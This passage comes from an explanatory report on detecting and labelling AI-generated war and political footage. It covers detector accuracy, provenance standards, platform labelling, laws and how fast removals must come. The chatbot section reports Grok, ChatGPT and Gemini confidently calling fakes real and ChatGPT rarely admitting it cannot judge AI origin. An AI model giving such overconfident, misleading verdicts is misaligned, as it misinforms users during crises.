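The commercial tools' accuracy on video was less impressive than these figures suggest. About four-fifths of the videos were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have been right 82% of the time. The best of the three commercial tools tested on video was right 77% of the time. Hive had the highest AUC of the three but was right only 45% of the time. Its scores helped distinguish fake videos from real ones, but the usual threshold worked badly for these videos. A user who doesn't already know which videos are fake has no good way to correct the threshold. Lin and colleagues also note that several companies claimed accuracy above 98%, while four of the image tools they tested scored below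 65%.

Detectors did even worse on war footage. The seven research detectors that Liang and colleagues tried had AUCs between 68% and 99% on earlier public tests, but on the team's crisis clips their average ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the generator. The detector that had ranked second of six on the older test came last. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best general-purpose model in the study, with a balanced accuracy of 63%, but its balanced accuracy fell to about 55% on the fakes that had fooled every human reviewer.

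Neither study shows how well commercial detectors handle war footage today. Liang and colleagues did not test any, and Lin and colleagues tested some in September 2025, mostly on American political material from 2023 and 2024.

### How often is a flag right?

Even an accurate detector, like a suspicious viewer, can be wrong about most of the files it flags if fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips. These rates are invented, and are better than most results on war footage. If a platform runs the detector on 10,000 clips and 100 of them are fake, it would flag about 90 fakes and 495 real clips.

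| | If 10% of clips are fake | If 1% of clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fake clips flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Real clips flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when only 1% of clips are fake, a platform that removed every flagged clip would take down more than five real clips for each fake, and in wartime some of those real clips would be evidence of attacks. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand real clips.

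A fact-checker is in a better position, because people have already picked out suspicious material. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-made falsehoods account for nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. If a quarter of the clips in a queue were fake, 86% of the clips this imaginary detector flagged would be fake.

The research detectors in the crisis study would do much worse. With their thresholds set to flag 5% of real clips, they caught only 3% to 8% of the fakes on average, depending on the generator. Since they flagged fakes about as often as real clips, a flag was almost no evidence that a clip was fake.

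### The limit on any detector

Better engineering can improve a detector only up to a limit, which depends on how different fakes are from real files. Statisticians measure the difference with total variation distance, or TV. If P(x) is the probability that a fake is the particular file x, and Q(x) is the same probability for a real file, then:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is 0 if fakes and real files follow exactly the same distribution, and 1 if no file could belong to both groups. It is also the largest possible difference between the share of fakes and the share of real files that fall into any one set. A detector just picks out a set of files to flag. If H is the share of fakes it flags and F is the share of real files it flags, H − F therefore cannot exceed TV. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) states this limit for generated images. It follows that:

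balanced accuracy = ½(H + 1 − F) = ½ + ½(H − F) ≤ ½ + TV/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between fake and real clips is 0.2, no detector can have a balanced accuracy above 60%. Suppose that 60% of fakes and 40% of real clips have a slightly blurred background, and that nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2, and the best possible rule is to flag the blurred clips, which catches 60% of the fakes and clears 60% of the real clips. More computing power would not improve these rates.

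Compression can make the limit stricter, because applying the same compression to real and fake files never increases the total variation distance between them and often reduces it.

Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated war footage, and detectors' poor results so far do not prove that it is small. Liang and colleagues found an AUC below 50% in 26 of 63 combinations of detector and generator, meaning that real clips tended to get higher fake scores than the fakes. Detectors that had learned the wrong clues could produce this result even if better clues were available. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which explains the same mathematics for AI-written text, also cautions that the limit TV places on detection does not mean detection must always fail.

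The limit also applies to one file at a time. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a result that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection is proportional to 1/TV², which is 25 when TV is 0.2. An investigator with dozens of clips from one account may therefore reach a firmer conclusion than someone with a single clip, if the clips share an origin and are not near-copies of each other.

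A watermark's hidden pattern can depend on a secret key, so that the output looks ordinary to anyone without the key. A detector with the key checks whether a file matches the pattern, which a real file would do only by chance. The total variation distance (TV) between marked and real files can therefore be close to 1 for somebody with the key, even if the files look identical to everyone else. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (2026) analyses schemes of this kind for text, and still finds a minimum error rate when the mark may alter the output only slightly. A watermark can remain detectable however realistic fakes become, but it doesn't help if the generator adds none or the copy has lost it.

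### What people add to the tools

Fact-checkers rarely rely on a score alone. When General Chaudhry's faked admission circulated in May 2025, the Indian fact-checkers at NewsMeter sent it to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a group that examines suspicious media. Five of seven audio classifiers identified the voice as synthetic with high confidence, so someone using only one of the other two might have missed the fake. The detection tool Hive also flagged the audio and marked three segments of the video track as possibly manipulated. Agreement among the five classifiers is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because detectors with similar training data can make the same mistakes.

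NewsMeter got a more conclusive result by searching for frames from the clip. It found the original press conference, at which Chaudhry spoke in Urdu, not English as in the fake, about operations against Baloch militants. Readers can verify this by watching the original, whereas they have no way to check a detector's score.

In the later video of India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, somebody had altered a real speech to make him admit losing six jets and 250 soldiers. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking outlet, ran separate parts of the video through a voice detector made by the company Hiya. The altered part scored 1 out of 100, meaning a likely deepfake, and other parts scored 98, meaning likely authentic. A single score for the whole clip might have hidden the difference. Soch Fact Check also found the original on the Indian army's YouTube channel, which let it compare the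 two versions sentence by sentence. Dwivedi never mentions those losses in the original.

Readers can also wrongly conclude from a correct detection that the event in the video never happened. On 16 November 2026, an Instagram account posted a video that purported to show damage to the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, after a Ukrainian drone attack. Lead Stories found that Hive rated the video 99.8% likely to be AI-generated and that the video carried Google's watermark. A comparison with a press photograph also showed that the rail bridge in the video had the wrong structure. But the attack was real. A second wave that night apparently brought down the bridge's arches and road deck, and Lead Stories had to add this to its article.

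Even a perfect detector would pass recycled footage. To check whether the footage is older than the war, PolitiFact advises readers to take a screenshot and run a reverse image search, which takes no knowledge of AI. TrueMedia's *Tools* says that a system at Georgetown University combines several detectors and that a person checks every decision a model makes.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a detection tool. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests on X to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. A chatbot can examine a picture, but it may also search for news about the event. Searching helps when somebody has already debunked the fake, but it can mislead when nobody has.

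DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's replies about an AI-made video of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv, which reached 6.8 million views. Grok answered users' questions about the video 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at the airport. Others denied it, sometimes within the same minute, or placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Accuracy improved only after people had written the note, which Grok cited 67 times in calling the video fake. In another case, Grok said AI footage of collapsing buildings was real, citing reputable outlets' reports on the war.

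Grok was still misidentifying footage in 2026. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes footage of an Israeli strike on Gaza that pro-government Iranian accounts presented as destruction in Israel. Grok identified it as recent footage from Tehran.

Other chatbots were also unreliable. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, made 20 videos of false claims with Sora, removed the visible watermark and asked three chatbots about each video in two ways. Without the watermark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Google's Gemini 78%. With it, Grok failed 30% of the time, ChatGPT 7.5% and Gemini never. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but the chatbot's answers mentioned this in only 2.5% of the tests.

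Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors in the first five months of a trial that began in February 2026. ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model all treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. A different Gemini model wrongly labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Some answers improved after Full Fact published its articles, but Grok still treated the power plant picture as real. Google objected that the trial used outdated models, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. By then, though, Gemini could probably have found Full Fact's articles.

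This may also explain why chatbots did so well on the political deepfakes that Lin and colleagues tested. Many of those fakes were a year or two old and had been in the news, and Lin and colleagues think the paid models' ability to look things up may have helped. The crisis clips that Liang and colleagues generated had not been in the news, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught only about 3% to 4% of them because it labeled almost everything real. Newer models may be better at judging the picture itself.

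*Fact-check? True!* cites a study of 188 posts with a more favourable result. Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the professionals agreed with each other (59.3%). But checking a written claim is a different task from recognising a new AI video. *Fact-check? True!* also cites research showing that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences, so even a correct answer may do little to slow a popular fake.

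### Did detection limit the spread?

A detector's speed matters little if nobody runs it early or acts on the result. NewsMeter and Alt News exposed the Chaudhry fake on 9 May, the day after it appeared, but several newsrooms had already reported it as real. The fact-checks may have prompted the newsrooms' later corrections and so limited its further spread, though the original press conference would have been enough to expose the fake without a detector.

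Meta's software flagged the Haifa clip on the first day, but the clip sat unreviewed in the fact-checkers' queue. A better classifier would not have helped unless it had moved the clip up the queue or triggered a label by itself. And if Meta had labelled everything its software flagged, it might have mislabelled a great many real videos.

There is no well-documented wartime case in which a detector clearly stopped a fake before it reached a large audience. Such cases may exist, because a fake that a platform blocked at upload would leave no public trace. Outsiders have mostly had to judge detectors by their failures, but platforms could settle the question by publishing how many AI-made war videos their software stops and how often it is wrong.

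Detectors might do more good at picture agencies and newsrooms, where staff can check material before publication. Screening every file would still be laborious, because at Deutsche Welle's daily volume of agency images, a tool that wrongly flagged 5% of real pictures would produce almost 7,000 false alarms a day. An agency could instead test a large batch from each new supplier. If SalamPix's pictures had scored much higher as a group than other agencies' photographs of Iran, there would have been reason to ask where they came from, even if no single score was conclusive. Heavy retouching or compression could also raise a supplier's scores, so the agency would still have to ask for the original files.

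## Do provenance standards reach the people who see the fake?

A detector estimates from a file's contents whether AI made it. A provenance record gives the file's origin in a form that software can verify, so it works as well on a perfect fake as on a crude one. But most people see war videos in a social media feed, and the record is often gone by the time a file appears there.

### How Content Credentials work

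Content Credentials are the main industry standard for such records. The group behind them, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), formed in 2021 from a project led by Adobe and another led by Microsoft and the BBC. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide that the American National Security Agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, compares the records to the nutrition label on food. They work in four steps:

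1. A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes a list of claims about the file, such as the camera model, the time, or the fact that AI made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the file's contents. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed formula produces from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives it too.
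3. It adds the hash to the claims and signs the whole record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
4. The viewer's software computes the hash again from the file it received, and checks the signature with the signer's public key, which anyone may have.

If m is the file's contents, c the claims and h the hash formula, the signer computes:

s = Sign(private key, c, h(m))

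The viewer's software accepts the record only if Verify(public key, c, h(m′), s) succeeds, where m′ is the file that arrived. The check fails if somebody changes even a single pixel, because that changes h(m′), or if they rewrite the date in the claims. A certificate from an organisation the software trusts links the public key to a particular company or device. Without it, a forger could sign in any name. When somebody edits the file in a compatible program, the program signs a new record that describes the edit and includes the old one, so the file accumulates a history.

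A valid signature shows who made the claims and that the file has not changed since, but the NSA guide stresses that it does not show the claims are true. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake, and the camera would sign an accurate record of taking that photograph.

Even so, an accurate date would often be enough to expose a mislabeled clip. If the person who filmed the 2015 explosion in Tianjin had used a camera that signs its footage, the date in the signed record would have exposed the clip when X users presented it as a scene from the Iran war. But those users could have deleted the record before posting.

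### How a watermark differs

Content Credentials usually sit in the file's metadata, and anyone can delete them without changing how the picture looks. A watermark such as Google's SynthID consists of tiny changes to the picture itself, so it can survive the loss of the metadata. Google says it designed SynthID to withstand cropping and filters, but Hany Farid told Full Fact that heavy editing can still damage or remove it.

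A watermark carries much less information than a signed record. Google has said that SynthID cannot show whether Google's AI created a whole picture or modified an existing one, so a real news photograph sharpened with a Google tool might test positive.

Viewers also need the right detector. Google has built its detector into the Gemini chatbot. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners on SynthID, so one check may eventually cover several companies' output. Other detectors are harder to find or easier to defeat. In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, looked at thirteen companies, found detectors for six, and fooled all but one of those detectors.

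The NSA guide recommends combining the two methods in Durable Content Credentials. These add a watermark and a fingerprint, which is a compact description of the picture that software can match with a stored copy. If a platform deletes the signed record, software can use the watermark or fingerprint to find a copy of the record, provided somebody has stored one.

### A missing mark proves little

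Marks that identify AI output are weaker protection against deliberate deception than camera signatures, because a propagandist has every reason to remove them. A photographer who wants to be believed has no reason to remove a signature that helps prove the footage is real. AI marks still reveal AI output from people who never thought about the mark or did not know it was there.

Nearly all genuine footage lacks a camera signature, so its absence is hardly suspicious. Bayes' rule shows how much this depends on adoption:

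odds that a clip is fake, given no signature = odds before × P(no signature | fake) / P(no signature | real)

If no fake has a valid camera signature and 1% of real clips have one, a missing signature barely raises the odds that a clip is fake, multiplying them by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If 90% of real clips had one, a missing signature would multiply the odds by 1/0.1, or 10. The NSA guide warns that wide adoption may lead the public to suspect unsigned media, even though people can have good reasons, such as privacy, for leaving out the provenance record.

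A missing AI label is also poor evidence that a clip is real. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 400 of the posts by hand. They counted 43 deepfakes under the EU's legal definition, which includes synthetic scenes. Only 14 of them had an AI label on the platform.

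Without those 14 posts, 29 of the remaining 386 were deepfakes, or about 7.5%, compared with 10.8% of all 400. A viewer who trusted every unlabelled post would have been only slightly safer than one who trusted everything. The true share of deepfakes may be higher, because the reviewers counted a post only if they could see clear signs of generation or manipulation, and would have missed the most convincing fakes.

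### From the generator to the feed

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials identifying it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told users anything, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

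Provenance information can also be lost earlier, or never added. At the time, the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor the visible logo. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking by commercial generators as limited but growing, and most common for images. A user can also take a screenshot, which creates a new file without the old metadata.

Platforms lose a file's provenance record partly because they compress uploads, which changes the data so that the original hash no longer matches. To preserve the history, a platform would have to sign a new record for its compressed copy. Removing some metadata also protects users, since a photograph's metadata may include where it was taken.

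A platform can still read the record before discarding it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for marks attached when the content was made. But they do not all look for the same marks, and in March 2026 the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, worked out some of the mismatches. Meta's generator put its AI notice in ordinary photo metadata, which Instagram apparently read and LinkedIn did not. Google and OpenAI put theirs in Content Credentials, which LinkedIn read and Instagram did not. Pinterest read both kinds, but it missed Google's notices because Google used a more complex version of the standard than OpenAI did.

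In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved.

In a newer test on 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten AI tools for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the 17 resulting files wherever the format allowed. A day later, 36 of the 59 posts had a label.

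| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the September test used more tools and far fewer files. But Instagram's improvement is probably real, because in September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used in its earlier test.

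OpenAI's tools embed several kinds of mark, but TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files and YouTube did not label the video. X labelled everything from its own generator, Grok, and from the three tools that use SynthID, but nothing from the other six, even though two of them, Adobe's and CapCut, had attached valid Content Credentials. X does not say how it detects AI content, so outsiders do not know why it labelled some tools' files and not others.

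A label also has to be where viewers will see it. In a larger collection of 10,722 posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the description, one or two clicks away. If Instagram treated the test uploads like those posts, people scrolling past would have seen a label on only about half of them (0.82 × 0.60).

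When the team downloaded its own posts, the platforms had removed most of the original marks, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own companies' marks. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its label to the downloaded copy. Someone who saves a labelled video from another platform and reposts it elsewhere may therefore pass on a file with no readable notice.

These upload tests were also easy for the platforms, because the testers left the marks intact. The 61% success rate is nearly twice the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes already circulating in risky contexts. Some of the gap may exist because people remove the marks or use tools that add none. The deepfakes in Rijsbosch and colleagues' hand-checked sample, which included posts found by searching for AI terms, had a median of 160,000 views.

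Platforms are still changing how they label AI content. In May 2026 YouTube introduced an internal detector that can label videos without a provenance mark, and the share of labelled videos in the larger collection rose sharply for uploads from that summer. But the detector can presumably make mistakes, and YouTube lets creators remove the labels it adds, so a propagandist could remove them too. X began testing automatic AI tags for posts in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). In December Instagram made creators more responsible for labelling (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). That may help with careless users, but people who intend to deceive will not label their own posts.

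### The pictures of Maduro's capture

American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. A fake picture of soldiers leading him from a plane had spread widely on X and Facebook before the White House released a photograph of him in custody. Its maker generated it with Gemini, cropped out the visible logo and posted it about 20 minutes after President Trump announced the capture, according to a news summary in Ground News' *Viral Image of Nicolás Maduro Being Led Away From Plane Isn’t Real*. The cropped image still carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

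EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* describes how fact-checkers in the European Broadcasting Union's network found the watermark in the fake picture and exposed it hours before the White House published a real one. This is the best case for provenance on record. Fakes spread more easily when footage that could settle a claim is scarce, but here the watermark settled it without footage. The fact-checkers also pointed to an impossible aircraft and meaningless uniform patches, but a better generator might have avoided those errors.

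People who ran the check or read a fact-check had the answer within hours, but it did not appear on the picture for everyone else to see. AFP reported in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, that fake and misleading posts about the capture drew millions of views in total and often drowned out authentic images.

Even someone who ran the check might have taken a negative result as a sign that the picture was real. Full Fact found that Google's image search flagged some copies but not others, perhaps because people had cropped, filtered or photographed the unflagged ones. Full Fact identified those by their resemblance to the flagged copies. EBU Spotlight advises looking for a cleaner copy after an inconclusive result.

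The watermark also exposed other fake pictures of Maduro. *Blonde's Selfie Is AI-Generated Image NOT A Real Photo With Nicolás Maduro* (Thompson, 2026) debunked a selfie, posted on X on 4 January, of a blonde woman with Maduro handcuffed behind her in a car. Another picture supposedly showed him in a solitary cell. Colombia Check, a fact-checking site, debunked it in January, but in March several Taiwanese news outlets, including FTV and the *Liberty Times*, used it in reports about his mental state. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking group, got a positive result for the picture from the SynthID detector, a check the newsrooms could have run before publishing.

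The watermark proved only that the pictures of Maduro's capture were fake, because he really had been captured. The same was true of the AI video of the Kerch Bridge. In the Iran war, SynthID helped Atkinson identify a fake picture of a burning American base in Erbil. There seems to be no comparable wartime case in which a camera's digital signature settled an argument over real footage.

### What the law now requires

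Most labelling laws are so new that they had no effect on the incidents that fact-checkers have documented.

| Place | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | AI companies disclose that realistic output is AI-made |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Platforms label AI content and attach provenance data |
| European Union | 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December for marking by generators already on the market | AI companies put machine-readable marks in output; professional users disclose deepfakes |
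| California | 2 August 2026 for generators, 1 January 2027 for large platforms, 1 January 2028 for cameras | Generators embed hidden disclosures; platforms detect and show provenance data; cameras offer signed records |

Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that only the marking duty had a transition period and nobody has to label material published before August. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, and the European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November. The company behind Grok was not among them, although Grok's files carried Content Credentials in the September test.

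European rules are weakest where the upload tests found most of the losses. The AI Act regulates the companies that make generators and the people who use them professionally. It exempts people who make a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional reasons. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could cover a large share of social media users. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society, but it lists labels only as one measure they might take.

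California's law deals with platforms more directly. From January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data in uploads and show it to users, with penalties of $5,000 per violation for each day it continues, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The duties on generators originally applied only to those with more than a million monthly users, but an amendment of 30 September 2026 removed that threshold with immediate effect, so they now apply to small companies too (Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026)).

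India put the duty on platforms from the start. Its government announced rules on 10 February 2026 that require clear labels on AI content, as Hairsine (2026) reports in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that the rules cover provenance. If they had applied in May 2025, platforms would have had to label General Chaudhry's faked admission, but only if they had recognised the voice as AI-made.

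When the Iran war began on 28 February 2026, the Indian and South Korean rules were in force and the European and Californian ones were not. The September upload test fell within the EU's transition period for existing generators. It is therefore too early to judge these laws by how many unlabelled fakes still circulate.

### What realism cannot change, and what still can go wrong

A signature check tests whether the holder of a particular key signed exactly this data, so making a fake more realistic does not help it pass. A forger would instead have to steal a key, trick a signing device or break the mathematics behind the signature.

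That strength doesn't help if the maker of a fake avoids marks altogether. On the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, the video tool Luma put only a visible watermark, which anyone can crop or cover. People can also run open-source generators on their own computers and switch off any marking. Laws may lead well-known companies to mark everything, but an intelligence service can choose tools that don't. Marks are likely to be more useful against people who make war videos for money, because many of them use whatever popular tool is cheapest.

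The biggest problem with provenance standards for real footage may be the safety of the person who films it. Residents of Tehran supplied the graphic videos that left little room for recycled fakes in June 2025. In Dubai, people deleted their footage because they weren't sure that publishing it was legal. A signed record of the device, time and place could help the authorities find such people, and a verified name would make finding them easy.

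Content Credentials are voluntary, and users can leave out their names. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) goes further, proposing to authenticate photographs through the camera's hardware and a shared blockchain while protecting privacy. But an anonymous signature that proves only that a real camera took the picture would not have exposed the Tianjin clip. Viewers need the time and place to settle most arguments about war footage, and those details could endanger the person who filmed it.

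A news organisation could get around this by checking the original file privately and signing the published copy in its own name. Viewers would not learn who filmed it, but they would have to trust the newsroom's checks. The agencies that passed on the SalamPix photographs unchecked could have signed those too.

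## How fast must platforms act to make a difference?

A platform probably has to act within the first few hours to prevent most views of a popular fake. In the documented cases, platforms usually took longer. A platform can use a signed record, a watermark or a fact-check to identify a fake, but much of the audience may have seen the post by then.

### A simple model

Suppose that half of a post's eventual views arrive within h hours, half of the remainder in the next h hours, and so on. This is exponential decay, and h is the post's half-life. If the platform removes the post after T hours, it prevents this share of the views:

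share prevented = 2^(−T/h)

For a post with a half-life of six hours, removal after three hours prevents about 71% of the views, removal after 12 hours prevents 25%, and removal after 24 hours prevents 6%. Removing it after three hours instead of four prevents about eight percentage points more of the views, while removing it after 23 hours instead of 24 adds less than one point.

Measured half-lives range from minutes to days. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated a median of about 80 minutes for tweets. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. News dates faster than most YouTube videos. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) found that a quarter of news videos got half of their first-day views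 within four hours, though this measure excludes later views.

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers and found that 90% of likes, comments and shares came within 30 hours, which implies a half-life of about nine hours. Viral posts kept drawing engagement for longer than others, so typical posts are a poor guide to how long successful fakes spread.

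Misleading posts on X seem to be similar. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,757 posts from spring 2023 that received a visible Community Note and averaged 2.7 million views. It reports how much each note reduced reposts after it appeared and reposts overall. Dividing the second reduction by the first gives the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared. That share was about 50% for notes that appeared within 12 hours, 28% for those that took 12 to 23 hours, and 11% for 23 to 47 hours. These shares correspond to half-lives of roughly 7 to 11 hours.

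| Removal after | Half-life of 80 minutes | 6 hours | 9 hours | 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59% | 89% | 93% | 97% |
| 3 hours | 21% | 71% | 79% | 90% |
| 12 hours | 0.2% | 25% | 40% | 66% |
| 24 hours | Almost nothing | 6% | 16% | 44% |

Exponential decay is only an approximation. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) found that views over several days rose and fell with the time of day, though they did not follow a power law, a common alternative with a longer tail. Some fakes may not fade at all on the first day. The Burj Khalifa video had 10 million views after 20 hours, an average of half a million an hour, and passed 12 million a few hours later. If "a few" means about four, it was still spreading at about that rate.

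### What the model leaves out

Copies usually make removal less effective. If one post would have received 40% of a fake's total views, removing only that post after three hours prevents 71% of its views, or about 28% of the fake's total. The platform can prevent more views if it uses the first copy to block later ones before anyone sees them.

Removing a fake late is more worthwhile if it would otherwise spread again. If a fake would return months later and draw half as many views as it did the first time, removing it after 24 hours prevents about 38% of its total views, compared with 6% without the revival. This assumes that the platform also blocks reposts, or that the revival would have relied on the original post.

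A public platform cannot remove copies from closed apps such as WhatsApp. If those copies account for half of all views, removing the public post after three hours prevents about 35% of total views, and even instant removal may prevent only half. Very early removal could prevent more than this, because fewer people would have had time to save the video and forward it.

The model also counts every view equally. According to Ward in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, Donald Trump said during the war that he had called his generals to check whether videos of the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* on fire were real. Removing a fake prevents little once it has reached the person who might act on it, however many views are still to come.

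### What happens if platforms take a day

Schneider and Rizoiu asked how much a platform achieves by deleting harmful posts after 24 hours. They treated a harmful post like an infection. Each post directly prompts n* more harmful posts on average, each of those prompts n* more, and the total, including the original, comes to 1/(1 − n*). Deletion lowers n* to a smaller number, n*_Δ, because a deleted post stops prompting others. The share of harmful posts avoided is then:

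reduction = (n* − n*_Δ) / (1 − n*_Δ)

They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022 on two contentious topics. For posts with the hashtag #climatescam, n* was typically 0.75, so one post led to a total of four. Deleting posts after 24 hours would have avoided about 29% of them. For #americafirst, n* was 0.44, and deleting posts after 24 hours would have avoided about 13%. To avoid 20%, a platform would have had to delete #americafirst posts within about 2.2 hours, but could have waited more than a day to delete #climatescam posts.

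These results look surprisingly good, since the typical half-lives were only 7 and 14 minutes and the simple model would predict almost no benefit after a day. Schneider and Rizoiu's model predicts a larger benefit partly because it gives posts a long tail of late reactions. It also assumes that the platform deletes every harmful post that follows from the original, each within 24 hours. If the platform deleted only the original #climatescam post, the same numbers imply a reduction of about 10%, not 29%. A platform that misses copies, as Meta did with the Haifa clip, would be closer to the lower figure.

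Actual removals often take much longer. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses platforms' reports to an EU database on content they removed as illegal in 2024. It estimates average delays of 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram and 286 for YouTube. But about 92% of the YouTube cases were copyright violations, which may be less urgent than a fake surrender. In categories closer to war, TikTok averaged 8 days for terrorist content and 47 for content it classed as national security.

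Truong and colleagues then simulated removals on a network of about 10,000 accounts. An average delay of one day reduced the number of times users saw illegal content by about 60%. One reason for this high figure is that their removal times varied, and the quickest removals prevent a great deal. If delays follow the exponential pattern they assumed, with an average of τ hours, the simple model becomes:

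average share prevented = h / (h + τ ln 2)

This gives 27% for a half-life of six hours and an average delay of 24 hours, compared with 6% if every removal takes exactly 24 hours. The average delay alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform is doing.

### Applying the model to real removals

Goldstein and colleagues provide the best check on the model. In their study, Facebook posts that disappeared in ordinary times had been up for a median of 21 hours. With a half-life of nine hours, the model predicts that removal prevented 20% of engagement, and the researchers estimated 21%. The close match is partly luck, because removal times varied and the data recorded them only to the nearest day.

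After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook took six days to begin removing many older posts. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that removing posts more than 30 hours after publication prevented only 0.6% of engagement. *When transparency falls short* found that several platforms' delays grew in the months after the 2024 European elections, which suggests that they may not have dealt with election posts until the vote was over.

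For most individual fakes, there is too little data to estimate how many views removal prevented. The Irish video of Catherine Connolly is unusual because both its removal time, almost 12 hours, and its view count, almost 30,000, are known. If its half-life was 105 minutes, removal prevented fewer than 300 further views. If it was nine hours, removal prevented about 20,000. Nobody has published the hourly counts needed to tell which is closer.

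Even less is known about the Zelensky video, because the platforms did not say when they removed it. TikTok deleted accounts behind the Pokrovsk clips after some had reached several million views, but nobody knows how many more views they would have received. The effect is clearer for the Haifa clip. Meta removed it months after it was posted, when under any of these half-lives there were almost no views left to prevent.

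### How much do Community Notes help?

Unlike removal, a Community Note leaves the post up and lets readers decide. If the note reduces later activity by a share e, the formula becomes e × 2^(−T/h).

To estimate e, Slaughter and colleagues compared each noted post with a weighted mix of posts that had followed a similar course but whose proposed notes never became visible. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44%, but views by only 13.5%. For a post with a half-life of six hours, a note added after three hours prevents just under 10% of all views, about as many as removing the post after 20 hours. The same note prevents about a third of reposts.

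In practice, most notes came too late to achieve that. Over a post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by 11.6% and views by 5.5%. Notes that appeared within 12 hours reduced total reposts by about 25%, while those that took more than 47 hours to appear had almost no effect. The late notes seemed to increase later views by about 14%, perhaps by drawing attention to posts that people had forgotten.

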